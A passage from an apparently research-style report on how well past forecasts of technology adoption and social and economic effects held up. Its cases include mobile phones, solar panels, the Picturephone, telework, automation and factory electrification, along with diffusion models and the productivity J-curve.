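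These results support using experience curves to forecast costs, but they are much less informative about adoption. Way and colleagues forecast what costs would be if the world installed a given amount, and they took the amounts from scenarios. Also, if output grows at a steady rate, a cost trend against output and one against time fit the past equally well, so the data can't show whether building more panels would make them cheaper sooner.

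### Six proposed causes

Several traits might explain why mobile phones and solar panels spread so fast. The Picturephone is a good test of these explanations because it had some of the same traits and still failed.

Falling unit costs could help explain why solar power and mobile phones both spread faster than forecast. They also distinguish solar power from nuclear power, which became more expensive to build in the United States while its forecasters expected rapid growth. But costs fall partly because of adoption, since manufacturers learn to make a product more cheaply as they produce more of it. AT&T never sold enough Picturephones to learn much this way. Demand can also exceed forecasts before a product is cheap, as it did for mobile phones, which a million Americans had bought by 1987.

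Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, argue that energy technologies made of many small units tend to spread and improve faster than those made of a few large ones. A manufacturer gets far more practice from making a million panels than from building ten reactors, and an investor loses less on a bad choice when each unit is small. Solar power fits this pattern well. So do mobile phones and their networks, because operators could begin with cells about ten miles in radius and split them as customers arrived. But the Picturephone was also a small, identical unit and attracted few customers, so this trait makes fast growth possible but does not ensure demand.

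Existing infrastructure helped in all three cases. Solar panels feed into the electricity grid, mobile calls reached other people over the landline network, and the Picturephone ran on ordinary telephone cable. The important difference is that the first mobile subscriber could call every telephone in the country, while an early Picturephone subscriber could see only a few dozen people. Mobile phones also needed a new network and, above all, radio spectrum. The Chicago service began twelve years after AT&T's technical proposal, and disputes over who should have the channels took up most of that time. If forecasters had counted the mobile phone's spread from the proposal in 1971, they might have been too optimistic about the first decade.

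Individual buying decisions explain the fast spread of mobile phones better than that of solar panels. Sheth and Sisodia note that even most corporate users of mobile phones were individuals acting on their own. Homeowners can put panels on a roof, but companies build large solar farms, which need land, permits and a grid connection. A technology also needs more than individual buyers to spread, since one person could subscribe to the Picturephone and it still failed.

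Network effects, where a product gains value as more people use it, don't reliably explain fast growth. They can speed up growth once a product has many users, but they are an obstacle before that. Solar panels spread quickly even though each extra panel generates at the same sunny hours as the others, which tends to lower the value of its electricity. Mobile phones became somewhat more valuable as more people could be reached away from home. The Picturephone depended on other users more than either of these, and it failed.

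Public subsidy mattered a great deal for solar power. Germany and other governments paid for panels when they were still an expensive way to generate electricity, which gave manufacturers the volume they needed to cut costs. American mobile phones had no comparable public support. Operators subsidized them by selling handsets at a loss, while for many years the government mainly delayed their spread. Governments have also supported nuclear power heavily without getting the growth seen in solar, so subsidy seems to produce fast growth only where more production makes the next unit cheaper.

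The most promising explanation is that these technologies both fell in cost as volume grew and were useful to their first buyers before anyone else adopted them. Three cases cannot establish this, especially since all three are famous and someone picking causes in hindsight can always find a combination that fits.

### Which traits were visible in advance

Forecasters could have seen most of the traits at the time. Anyone in 1983 could have worked out that a cellular phone would connect to every landline. New York's waiting list of 2,000 people showed that there was demand, although it was too short to suggest 100 million customers. Forecasters could also have seen that prices would fall. In 1984 Martin Cooper, the engineer who had developed Motorola's portable phone, expected portables to cost as little as $1,000 within five years, but nobody in Leinster's article suggested that operators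 would one day give them away.

Solar analysts had years of data on falling costs and rapid growth, so their repeated assumption of constant installations is hard to excuse. Still, extending the growth rate would not have been a safe rule, since forecasters who did that for nuclear power were badly wrong. Checking whether unit costs were rising or falling would have distinguished solar from nuclear. The experience-curve studies are some evidence that this check would have helped at the time, because Meng and colleagues gave their models only the data available when each forecast began.

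The size of the market was much harder to predict than its direction. Forecasters usually start with the people who would buy the current product at its current price, but a large fall in price brings in customers whom nobody has surveyed. They might have done better to forecast the price first and then estimate how many people would buy at that price, with a wide range for both.

Software that runs on devices people already own has most of these traits from the start. Its makers can add a user without building a cell tower or installing a panel, and one person can decide to try it in a few minutes. Another copy costs almost nothing, but most generative AI runs on its maker's computers, so each use costs the maker money. Investors often cover that cost at first, much as mobile operators did with handsets. Generative AI may have spread so quickly among individuals partly because a writing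 assistant is useful even if no one else has it, unlike a messaging app or the Picturephone.

Software loses some of these advantages inside organisations. An employee can open an account alone, but a hospital or bank buys software as slowly as it buys other equipment. Forecasters who use the mobile phone as their model for such software should therefore expect individuals to adopt it much faster than firms change how they work.

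## Forecasts of social and economic effects

The scored collections contain few forecasts of social and economic effects, partly because such effects are hard to measure. The telephone's effects on friendship, crime and the shape of cities, for example, cannot be counted the way its subscribers can. Most of the evidence comes from studies of single technologies, in which researchers collected old expectations and compared them with what they could establish about the outcome.

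### The telephone

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool led a study of this kind, *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). He and his colleagues at MIT searched writings from 1876 to the Second World War for predictions about the telephone's effects on society, then asked which forecasters had been right and why. They had to judge many outcomes from histories and sociological studies that contained surprisingly little about those effects, so their results can't be summarised as a realisation rate like those of Albright or Mullins.

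The people building the telephone system made the best forecasts. Pool thought this was because they had to work out both what the equipment could do and who would pay for it. In 1878, when most telephones connected only two places, Alexander Graham Bell wrote from London to the organisers of a new telephone company, describing cables that would run from a central office to houses, shops and factories so that any subscriber could talk to any other. Journalists and reformers, rather than the telephone's developers or experts on policing, forecast that the telephone would defeat crime.

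Bell and his colleagues had an advantage, though, because they could make their forecasts come true by building what they had described. Bell's letter was also about a service and its customers, which is closer to adoption than to impact. Insiders could be as wrong as anyone about effects. In 1891 John Carty, later AT&T's chief engineer, correctly called telephony without wires an interesting possibility. Elon University prints both that forecast and his mistaken one that a world telephone system would join all peoples "into one brotherhood" and bring peace on earth.

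Many forecasts of the telephone's effects conflicted. Some people thought it would help the police, and others thought it would help criminals. Some expected it to draw people out of the cities, but Rayman notes in an essay on early telephone predictions that by 1902 experts on cities were crediting it with making skyscrapers practical. Both effects were possible, since a firm with telephones could put its managers in a downtown tower and its factory in a suburb. To predict whether cities would become denser, a forecaster would have needed to estimate the size of each effect, and nobody had a way to do that.

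Even afterwards, it was hard to tell which forecasters had been right. Claude Fischer of the University of California studied how Americans had used the telephone up to the mid-twentieth century and concluded in *America Calling* (1992) that nobody could prove any of the predicted changes had occurred. Rayman quotes Fischer's view that the telephone "did not radically alter American ways of life". Pool had faced the same difficulty, and wrote that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction" in a passage that appears in American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*.

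### Ogburn on aviation

In 1946 the sociologist William Fielding Ogburn published *The Social Effects of Aviation*, which forecast the likely effects of aircraft on 21 areas of life, from population and religion to crime and marketing. Dominick Pisano, a Smithsonian curator writing in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight*, admires Ogburn for his restraint in a time of misguided optimism and for listening to ordinary people instead of the industry's promoters. The sociologist Daniel Bell was less impressed, and in a passage reprinted on Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* page he marvels at Ogburn's prediction that aviation would probably reduce the number of births slightly.

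Ogburn reached this prediction by analogy. Families had put off having children to afford a car, so he expected some to do the same to afford an aeroplane. This forecast of social effects depended on a forecast that aircraft would become a common household purchase, which they never did.

Ogburn predicted that births would be slightly lower than they would have been without aircraft. Births in the United States rose from under three million in 1945 to over four million a year by the mid-1950s, but no birth statistic could have confirmed or refuted his prediction. We can reject it only because we know that few families bought planes.

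Ogburn knew that people might not use an invention. His 1947 article, excerpted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, considers machines that would receive a newspaper by radio and print it in the home. Ogburn declined to predict how widely people would use them, because a printed paper delivered by mail or messenger was a cheap substitute. A similar forecast by one of the Japanese panels later failed because demand was low. Ogburn did better on newspapers than on aeroplanes, perhaps because he asked what people would be giving up.

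### Telework and the journeys it was supposed to replace

The idea that electronic communication would replace commuting became popular around 1970. According to Route Fifty's *50 years of bold predictions about remote work* (2020), Alan Kiron of the US Patent Office described it in The Washington Post in 1969. During the oil crisis of 1973, Jack Nilles's group at the University of Southern California began studying a Los Angeles insurance company with more than 2,000 employees. Their commutes averaged 34.4 kilometres a day and together cost $2.73 million a year. The group concluded in 1976 that technology would soon make it cheaper for organisations to decentralise. Few homes had a computer then, so its plans relied mainly on small offices near employees' homes.

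Other forecasters were bolder. In 1971 AT&T reportedly expected all Americans to be working from home by 1990. Nilles thought that up to 10 million might be telecommuting by then if trends remained favourable, according to Interesting Ideas' *Work From Home*. The US Department of Transportation later estimated that about two million were doing so in 1992. In 1991 the writer George Gilder asked why anyone would commute once every home had a computer on a fibre network, in a passage collected by Elon University. Two years later the management writer Peter Drucker said that the tools for moving office work to people were "already here". But an IBM survey of English-speaking countries in 2014 found that only 9 per cent of employees teleworked at least some of the time.

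Nilles told Government Executive (2015) that his team's forecasts of computing had been "right in general" and that organisational culture had mattered far more to the rate of acceptance. Managers who could not see their staff assumed they were not working, and many employees liked having colleagues around. This is one of the clearest cases for the popular view that forecasters understand machines better than how people will use them. But limited capability also caused some of the delay. Drucker listed two-way video among the available tools, although a home modem in 1993 was far too slow to carry a usable picture.

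Forecasters also misjudged who would work from home. The sociologist Starr Roxanne Hiltz, quoted by Interesting Ideas, thought first of secretaries, clerks and programmers. Nilles described a debate over whether to expect an "electronic cottage" or an "electronic sweatshop". When home working became common, well-paid professionals and managers did much more of it than clerical staff.

Telework could succeed without producing the expected fall in travel. H. G. Wells thought the telephone would reduce traffic jams, and Julius Molnar of AT&T hoped the Picturephone would do the same. Dutch officials wanted to know why such forecasts kept failing, so Geels and Smit (1997), in *De invloed van de informatiemaatschappij op verkeer en vervoer*, collected past predictions of how information technology would affect traffic and compared them with events. Their later article, *Failed technology futures*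 (2000), identifies seven pitfalls in such predictions.

Forecasts can go wrong by treating a new activity as a one-for-one substitute for an old one. Working from home removes some commutes, but it can also lead people to live farther from work. Someone who used to drive 20 miles to work five days a week, and now goes in only twice, may move to a cheaper house 50 miles away and drive the same weekly distance as before.

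Another mistake is to assume that the amount of activity is fixed and that a new technology only redistributes it. Communication can replace some trips, but it also creates others, because people who can easily stay in touch with distant customers and friends sometimes go to see them. *ICT Innovation and Sustainability of the Transport Sector* describes this new demand for transport as increasingly evident. New technology can also create work in jobs it was expected to eliminate. Caslon Analytics, without giving a source, attributes to the US General Accounting Office a 1981 forecast that electronic mail would put two-thirds of postal workers out of work by 2000. The Postal Service employed more people in 2000 than in 1981, partly because computers had made it cheap for companies to print and address millions of advertisements.

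Even without these errors the effect on traffic would have been modest, as a rough calculation shows:

fall in driving = share of workers × share of days at home × commuting's share of driving × (1 − share of saved distance that returns as other trips)

If a quarter of workers do their jobs from home two days in five, commuting falls by 10 per cent. If commuting makes up 30 per cent of all driving, total driving then falls by 3 per cent. If people drive a third of the saved distance on other trips, total driving falls by only 2 per cent. Ordinary growth in traffic could offset that reduction within a year or two.

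Geels and Smit also argue that sweeping early promises are a normal part of how technologies develop. Expectations influence what people work on and fund, and more realistic assessments follow later. If so, many early forecasts were made partly to attract support, and their failure is weaker evidence of what careful forecasters could have known.

The Covid-19 pandemic then forced employers to try the telework Nilles had proposed. The US Census Bureau found that 5.7 per cent of American workers worked mainly from home in 2019, 17.9 per cent in 2021 and 13.8 per cent in 2023. Most of the equipment needed had existed before 2020, so the speed of the change is good evidence that habits and management had held telework back. Nilles was cautious about whether the change would last. In Computing's *Fifty years of telecommuting*, he recalled that Californians had telecommuted after the earthquake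 of 1989 and returned to their offices once the roads were repaired. Some workers returned to their offices after the pandemic too, but the share working mainly from home in 2023 was still more than twice the share in 2019.

Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2019, 2.9 trillion in 2020 and about 3.3 trillion again in 2023. They might have driven more without telework, and the population had grown a little. Public transport also lost many of its commuters, so some of the journeys that people stopped making had been by train. Still, anyone who predicted in 2019 that home working would more than double would have been right, but would have been wrong to conclude that roads would be much emptier.

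### Automation and employment

In March 1964 a group of American academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. Besides revolutions in weaponry and human rights, they described "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. They believed it would give the economy almost unlimited productive capacity while requiring less and less human labour. They proposed that the government guarantee everyone an income, since most people would be unable to earn a living.

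Congress set up a commission on automation later that year. Its members included Daniel Bell, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson Jr of IBM. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It accepted that output per hour was growing faster than before the war, at about 3 per cent a year compared with 2. But it thought unemployment would depend on total demand for goods and services, which could keep pace if the government managed it properly. Most displaced workers would then find other jobs, though some would need help.

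The commission was much closer to the truth. Unemployment fell from 5.2 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969. A large tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War also raised demand, so the fall doesn't prove that the commission's reasoning was correct. The memorandum's technical premise was also wrong. If machines had been rapidly taking over production, output per hour would have soared, but its growth slowed sharply after 1973. The signatories' argument about what happens to workers when machines can do almost everything may also be wrong, but it has never been tested.

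*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. This became the most quoted number in the debate over automation and jobs. With help from machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations as either automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on these labels and on nine features of the work, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They then used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. The 47 per cent is the share of workers whose occupation had a probability above 0.7.

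This was a capability forecast with a vague date. Frey and Osborne thought that these jobs could be automated "over the next decade or two", but they explicitly did not try to estimate how many would be, because that would also depend on wages, the cost of the machines, regulation and public resistance. Many journalists and politicians nevertheless reported that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. The figure isn't even an expected share of automatable jobs, because it counts every job in occupations whose probability of being automatable is above 0.7 and ignores the rest.

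Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) challenged the 47 per cent estimate in a paper for the OECD. People with the same job title do different things, and many jobs include some tasks that machines can't do. Using survey data on what individual workers did, they put the share of highly automatable jobs at 9 per cent, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. The technology was the same in both estimates, so the gap came largely from whether researchers assessed whole occupations or individual jobs.

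In another OECD paper, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) examined employment growth in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew in all of them, and grew more in countries where automation risk had been higher. Within countries, however, it rose by only 6 per cent in high-risk occupations, compared with 18 per cent in low-risk ones. Measures of technical susceptibility were therefore of some use in predicting which jobs would grow slowly, but not whether total employment would fall.

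Forecasts for individual occupations can combine errors about capability and adoption. Frey and Osborne gave heavy-truck drivers a 79 per cent chance of being automatable, but the number of these drivers in the United States rose from about 1.6 million in 2013 to 2 million in 2023. They gave writers about 4 per cent, because they regarded creative work as one of the main obstacles to automation. Within ten years language models were producing fluent prose, while driverless trucks were still rare. The forecast's two decades end in 2033, so it could still prove more or less accurate than it has so far.

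### Herbert Simon's two forecasts

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, forecast both what machines would be able to do and how they would affect the economy in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). He expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. He also expected full employment to continue and productivity to rise at about the same pace as before. When critics worried about a world without work, he replied in *The New York Review of Books* in 1966 that the coming problems were "of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance".

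Simon used comparative advantage to reconcile these seemingly conflicting forecasts. Suppose that in an hour a machine can do ten sets of accounts or ten haircuts, and a person can do one set of accounts or five haircuts. The machine is better at both. In the time it takes to give one haircut, the machine could do a full set of accounts, while the person could do only a fifth of a set in the time they take to give one. As long as machines are limited in number, the economy produces more if people cut hair. The argument doesn't establish what the hairdresser will earn, and it is little reassurance if firms can build another machine for less than a person needs to live on.

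By 1985 machines could do only a small part of human work, so the capability forecast had failed badly, but the economic forecast had roughly held. The share of American adults in work had risen from about 56 per cent in the mid-1960s to about 60 per cent, mostly because more women had taken jobs. Unemployment was 7.2 per cent, however, which few economists of the 1960s would have called full employment.

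Simon was therefore wrong about capability but right about economic impact, the reverse of the usual pattern. His success deserves less credit than it seems to, since he was predicting full employment in a world where machines could do everything. People kept their jobs at least partly because machines could not do them. His economic reasoning may have been sound, but employment in 1985 is not evidence for or against it, nor is it evidence against the pessimists of 1964. Testing either view would require a period in which machines can do most work.

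### Why effects are harder to forecast

These cases help explain why Wise found predictions of technology's effects less accurate than predictions of technical change. One reason is that effects usually depend on whether people adopt the technology, as in Ogburn's forecast of births. The same dependence helped Simon, because a forecast of no change can come true when the technology never arrives.

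Effects also depend on how people respond, and their responses can offset the original change. Commuters move further out, companies find new things to post, and governments cut taxes when unemployment rises. Sometimes people respond to the forecast itself. If a government retrains workers because experts warned of mass unemployment, and unemployment stays low, the experts will look wrong even if their warning was useful.

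Forecasters of a technology's effects must also think of which effects to consider. A forecaster of capability usually starts from a known goal, such as a faster aircraft, but there is no ready list of possible effects. Early observers of the telephone thought of it partly as a way to broadcast. American Heritage describes a service that Theodore Puskas founded in Hungary in 1893, which sent news, concerts and lectures by telephone and eventually had more than 6,000 subscribers. People did want news and entertainment at home, but radio soon provided it better. The economist Nathan Rosenberg observes in *Lack of imagination can stifle progress* that witnesses to the birth of the telephone, the laser and the computer often failed to imagine their social and economic effects.

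Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* describes a 1982 study by the Institute for the Future, then led by Roy Amara, of teletext and videotex, early systems for showing text and services on a home screen. The researchers estimated that 40 per cent of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. Videotex failed in the United States, but by August 2000 about 42 per cent of households had the internet, which served much the same purpose. The researchers also expected homes to double as workplaces. This was still uncommon in 2000 and became widespread only about twenty years later, during the pandemic.

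## Measured speeds of diffusion and delays in productivity

Economists have measured how long technologies take to spread, and how much longer they take to raise productivity. Some technologies spread much faster than others. Farmers in Iowa took about four years to switch most of their corn to hybrid seed, while American factories took more than thirty years to switch to electric motors.

### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

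Hybrid corn yields more than ordinary corn, but farmers have to buy new seed every year. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, asked why some parts of the United States had taken it up much earlier and faster than others. For each state and crop-reporting district, Griliches fitted a logistic curve, the usual mathematical form of the S-curve, to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed:

share in year *t* = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

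Here *K* is the ceiling at which use levels off, *b* is the speed and *a* sets the starting date. Griliches summarised each area's history with these three numbers. According to AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*, the curves accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation in the data. Griliches (1960) found the same shape in the spread of combine harvesters, balers and other farm machines.

Griliches also explained each number in economic terms. Seed companies first bred hybrids for the areas where they expected to sell the most seed, so the size of the local market largely determined the start. The extra profit farmers could make from hybrids helped explain the speed and the ceiling.

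The speed determines how long the main part of the rise takes. The share reaches 10 per cent of its ceiling when *a + bt* equals −ln 9, and 90 per cent when it equals +ln 9, so the time between them is:

2 ln 9 ÷ b ≈ 4.39 ÷ b

At a rate of 0.3 a year, this takes about 15 years, and at 0.2 it takes 22. At Iowa's rate of about 1, it takes a little over four years.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

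An S-curve fits well once the rise is over, but a forecaster has to use it near the beginning, when growth is almost exponential whatever the ceiling. The three curves below all start at 1 per cent and reach 4.33 per cent in year 5, with rates of 0.33, 0.31 and 0.30 a year.

| Year | Use if the ceiling is 20% | Use if the ceiling is 50% | Use if the ceiling is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37% | 1.35% | 1.35% |
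| 3 | 2.49% | 2.44% | 2.42% |
| 5 | 4.33% | 4.33% | 4.33% |
| 10 | 11.8% | 15.3% | 16.9% |
| 15 | 17.7% | 33.6% | 47.6% |
| 25 | 19.9% | 48.9% | 94.8% |

Over the first five years, the curves differ by at most 0.07 percentage points. A random survey of 10,000 people would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points at this level of use, which is too large to show whether a fifth of the population or all of it will eventually adopt the product.

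The ceiling on adoption becomes easier to estimate once adoption reaches about half of it, when the number of new users each year stops rising. By then, most of the uncertainty that made a forecast valuable is gone. Earlier on, a forecaster needs other evidence about the ceiling, such as how many people could benefit from the product and at what price.

### Imitation and falling costs

The logistic curve describes the spread of a technology without explaining it. Griliches later noted that the curve treats time as "essentially exogenous", meaning that use rises simply because years pass. The two main explanations of why use should follow an S-curve lead to very different forecasts when a price falls quickly.

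One is that people copy each other. The marketing scholar Frank Bass gave this idea its best-known form in 1969:

share of remaining non-users who adopt in a year = p + q × (share already using it)

*p* is the rate at which non-users adopt on their own initiative, and *q* measures the influence of existing users. If *p* is 0.03 and *q* is 0.4, 3 per cent of non-users adopt in the first year, but once half the population has adopted, 23 per cent of the remaining non-users do so each year. Growth slows later because few non-users are left. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo's *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* places such explanations among "epidemic" models, in which information from users reduces non-users' doubts.

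The other explanation is that users differ in how much they would gain, and each adopts when the benefit exceeds the cost. If a machine's yearly benefit to firms averages $1,000 and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $300, only about 2 per cent of firms would gain from using it at a yearly cost of $1,600. At $1,300 the share is 16 per cent, at $1,000 it is half, and at $700 it is 84 per cent. A steady fall in cost therefore produces an S-curve even if no firm pays attention to the others. Use rises from 2 to 84 per cent in nine years if the cost falls by $100 a year, and in three years if it falls by $300 a year.

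Suppose that the cost drops from $1,600 to $700 overnight. In the threshold model, 84 per cent of firms adopt immediately. In the basic Bass model, which does not include price, use rises from 2 per cent to only about 6 per cent in the following year. Later versions include price, but people still need time to hear about the product from others.

A good fit to past data can't show which explanation is right, because both produce the same shape. Both probably apply to most technologies, since a firm has to know about a machine before it can compare the benefit with the cost. But the threshold model helps correct forecasts that extend past growth. It implies that use can accelerate sharply when a falling price reaches the range where most potential users would benefit, as may have happened with mobile phones.

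### The 45-year adoption lag

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Its widely cited estimate is that countries adopted these technologies, on average, 45 years after their invention.

This lag is the time between a technology's invention anywhere in the world and its arrival in a particular country, not the time it takes to become common. A country would count as having adopted the telephone once a few businesses had installed one. The average covers all countries, including many poor ones that technologies reached very late. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) gives average lags of 130 years for mechanical spindles and 110 for ships, from later work with a similar method. In a country that invents a technology, the lag can be close to zero,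 although wide use there may still take decades.

Comin and Hobijn did not look up the year when each technology arrived. They inferred it from the bend in a graph of the technology's use. In a simplified version of their model, which Fink and colleagues set out, one part of the growth in use is proportional to

1 ÷ (years since the technology arrived)

This part is ten times as large five years after arrival as after fifty. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the technology probably arrived recently. Researchers can use the method to date arrivals that nobody recorded, but the accuracy of the dates depends on the accuracy of the model. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) obtained precise and plausible estimates for two-thirds of the 1,278 technology-country pairs that had enough data.

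The figures also vary widely around the average. The earlier version reported an average of 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 per cent of the variance and differences between countries for 18 per cent, so knowing the technology would help a forecaster more than knowing the country.

Adoption lags have been shrinking for two centuries. Fink and colleagues extended the analysis to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years, which fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 after 2000. Some of this fall may not be real, because the data don't yet include the countries slowest to adopt recent technologies. Any check of the gaps the Japanese panels expected would face the same problem.

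### How much countries use what they have

The date a technology arrives matters less than it once did for the income gap between rich and poor countries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) estimated the date of arrival and the intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in arrival dates but falling further behind in how much they used each technology. Much of the divergence in incomes came from differences in arrival dates in the nineteenth century and from differences in intensity of use in the twentieth.

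Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones. The gap has widened for older technologies, but the researchers see early signs that it is narrowing for those introduced since 2000.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer follow a logistic S-curve once the measure includes how much each adopter uses them. The share of households with a telephone cannot exceed 100 per cent, but the number of calls they make can keep rising. An adoption forecast that counts users may therefore come true long before use is heavy enough to affect the economy. If a few users account for most of the activity, the economic effect may come first.

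### How factories switched to electricity

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the electrification of American factories to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. He argued that electric motors had also been in use for decades before they made much difference, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. David drew on Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), which reconstructed the change from engineers' accounts.

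A factory of the 1880s usually had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of every floor near the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power from the shafts down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and when a shaft broke, every machine in a room could stop.

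Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The switch to electricity let mills draw power from a distant river but did not change the work inside.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began to use "group drive", in which several electric motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 such motors. A manager could shut down one department while the others kept working, and new factories could have wings that a single line of shafting could not easily reach. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production, so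 the saving barely affected the total.

The largest gains came from giving each machine its own motor ("unit drive"). Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move them when the product changed, and run cranes through the space where the shafts had been. New factories could be lighter and have a single floor. In 1901 Francis Crocker, an engineering professor, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same space, machines and workers. These were enthusiastic early users, so the typical gain may have been smaller, but it was probably still worth much more than the coal.

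Several things delayed this last step. Unit drive needed five to seven times the total motor capacity of group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products. Many factories also lacked cheap power from outside. In 1909, factories still generated the electricity for 64 per cent of motor capacity in manufacturing, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 per cent. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay mainly to the old buildings and equipment, which still worked and were not worth scrapping. Owners made the full change mainly when they built new plants, which many did in the investment boom of the 1920s.

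| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The shares fit a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent and a rate of about 0.12 a year, which implies a rise from 10 to 90 per cent in about 37 years. Output per hour rose by only 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919, although the electric share more than doubled, and then by 72 per cent in the next decade. Total factor productivity in manufacturing (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929.

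David and Wright found that the acceleration reached 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. This breadth suggests a common cause, such as a general-purpose technology, one that is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. They also found that capital productivity rose most in the industries that electrified most.

Some engineers had foreseen the change. Devine quotes one who was confident in 1904 that even very small machines would "soon" have their own motors. He was right about the technology but too early on the date. Unit drive did not become the main form of electric drive until after the First World War, and an engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many purposes in 1926. A speaker at an engineers' meeting in 1895 correctly forecast an effect of the change. Like the telephone's developers, he knew the work his forecast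 concerned. He expected that removing the shafts would let small electric cranes transform the handling of materials, and by 1912 their value was taken for granted.

### The productivity J-curve

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue that disappointing productivity figures are normal for a time after a general-purpose technology arrives, and that they are partly due to measurement error.

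Their explanation depends on complementary investment, the spending on skills, software and reorganisation that a technology needs before it raises productivity. Statisticians count a new warehouse as output in the year a firm builds it and as capital afterwards. But if the firm's staff spend a year redesigning how they work, statisticians count their hours as an input and usually record no output, even though the new methods are a valuable asset.

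A hypothetical economy produces 100 units a year. Each year for five years, it diverts 5 units' worth of effort into reorganisation, and each unit invested adds 0.2 units to production every year afterwards. Measured output falls to 95 in the first year and recovers to 99 by the fifth. In the sixth year the reorganisation ends and output rises to 105. If measured labour and capital have not changed, measured productivity falls by 5 per cent and then rises above its old level, roughly tracing a letter J on a graph. The economy did not become less efficient during the dip, because the diverted effort was producing an asset that nobody counted. The later gain is the return on that asset.

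The error in measured growth eventually disappears, even if firms keep investing in reorganisation. Once unmeasured investment and the stock of unmeasured assets grow at the same steady rate, the omitted output and the omitted input offset each other.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate investment that does not appear in accounts. If an extra dollar of computers goes with much more than an extra dollar of a firm's market value, some of the difference may reflect the training and new processes that came with the computers. Using this method, they estimated that the level of American total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. They found that the effects of AI-related investment at the time were small but growing.

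These estimates depend heavily on share prices. A firm's market value can also be high because it has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and the method could wrongly count that extra value as useful reorganisation. The estimates also leave most of the slowdown in productivity growth unexplained. A gap that widens from 11.3 to 15.9 per cent over 13 years adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while annual growth in American labour productivity fell by well over one point after 2004.

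The J-curve also makes a forecast of large effects harder to refute. Measured productivity could be weak because firms are building hidden assets or because the technology is not very useful. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need direct evidence of the investment, such as spending on training or the hours staff work on new systems. A forecaster who relies on the J-curve should give a date by which measured productivity will have risen.

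### Objections to using electricity as a template

The time a major technology takes to raise productivity varies too much for electricity's lag of about 40 years to serve as a general rule. Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, found a lag of 40 to 50 years for both electricity and computing, but for steam it was about 140 years from the original invention, or 90 from James Watt's engine. The choice of starting date changes the lag for steam by 50 years, and a forecaster has to make that choice for a new technology without knowing which version will matter.

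Computing power fell in price faster than electricity did, which is a reason to expect computers to spread faster. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, points out that computing power became more than two thousand times cheaper in about 45 years, while the price of electricity began to fall only in its fourth decade. Many existing mills kept water power because it stayed cheaper than electricity, whereas computers soon displaced mechanical calculators, which could not compete on cost. The threshold model also predicts faster adoption when prices fall faster. But Edquist and Henrekson found similar lags for electricity and computing, which suggests that cheap computers did not speed up the reorganisation of work.

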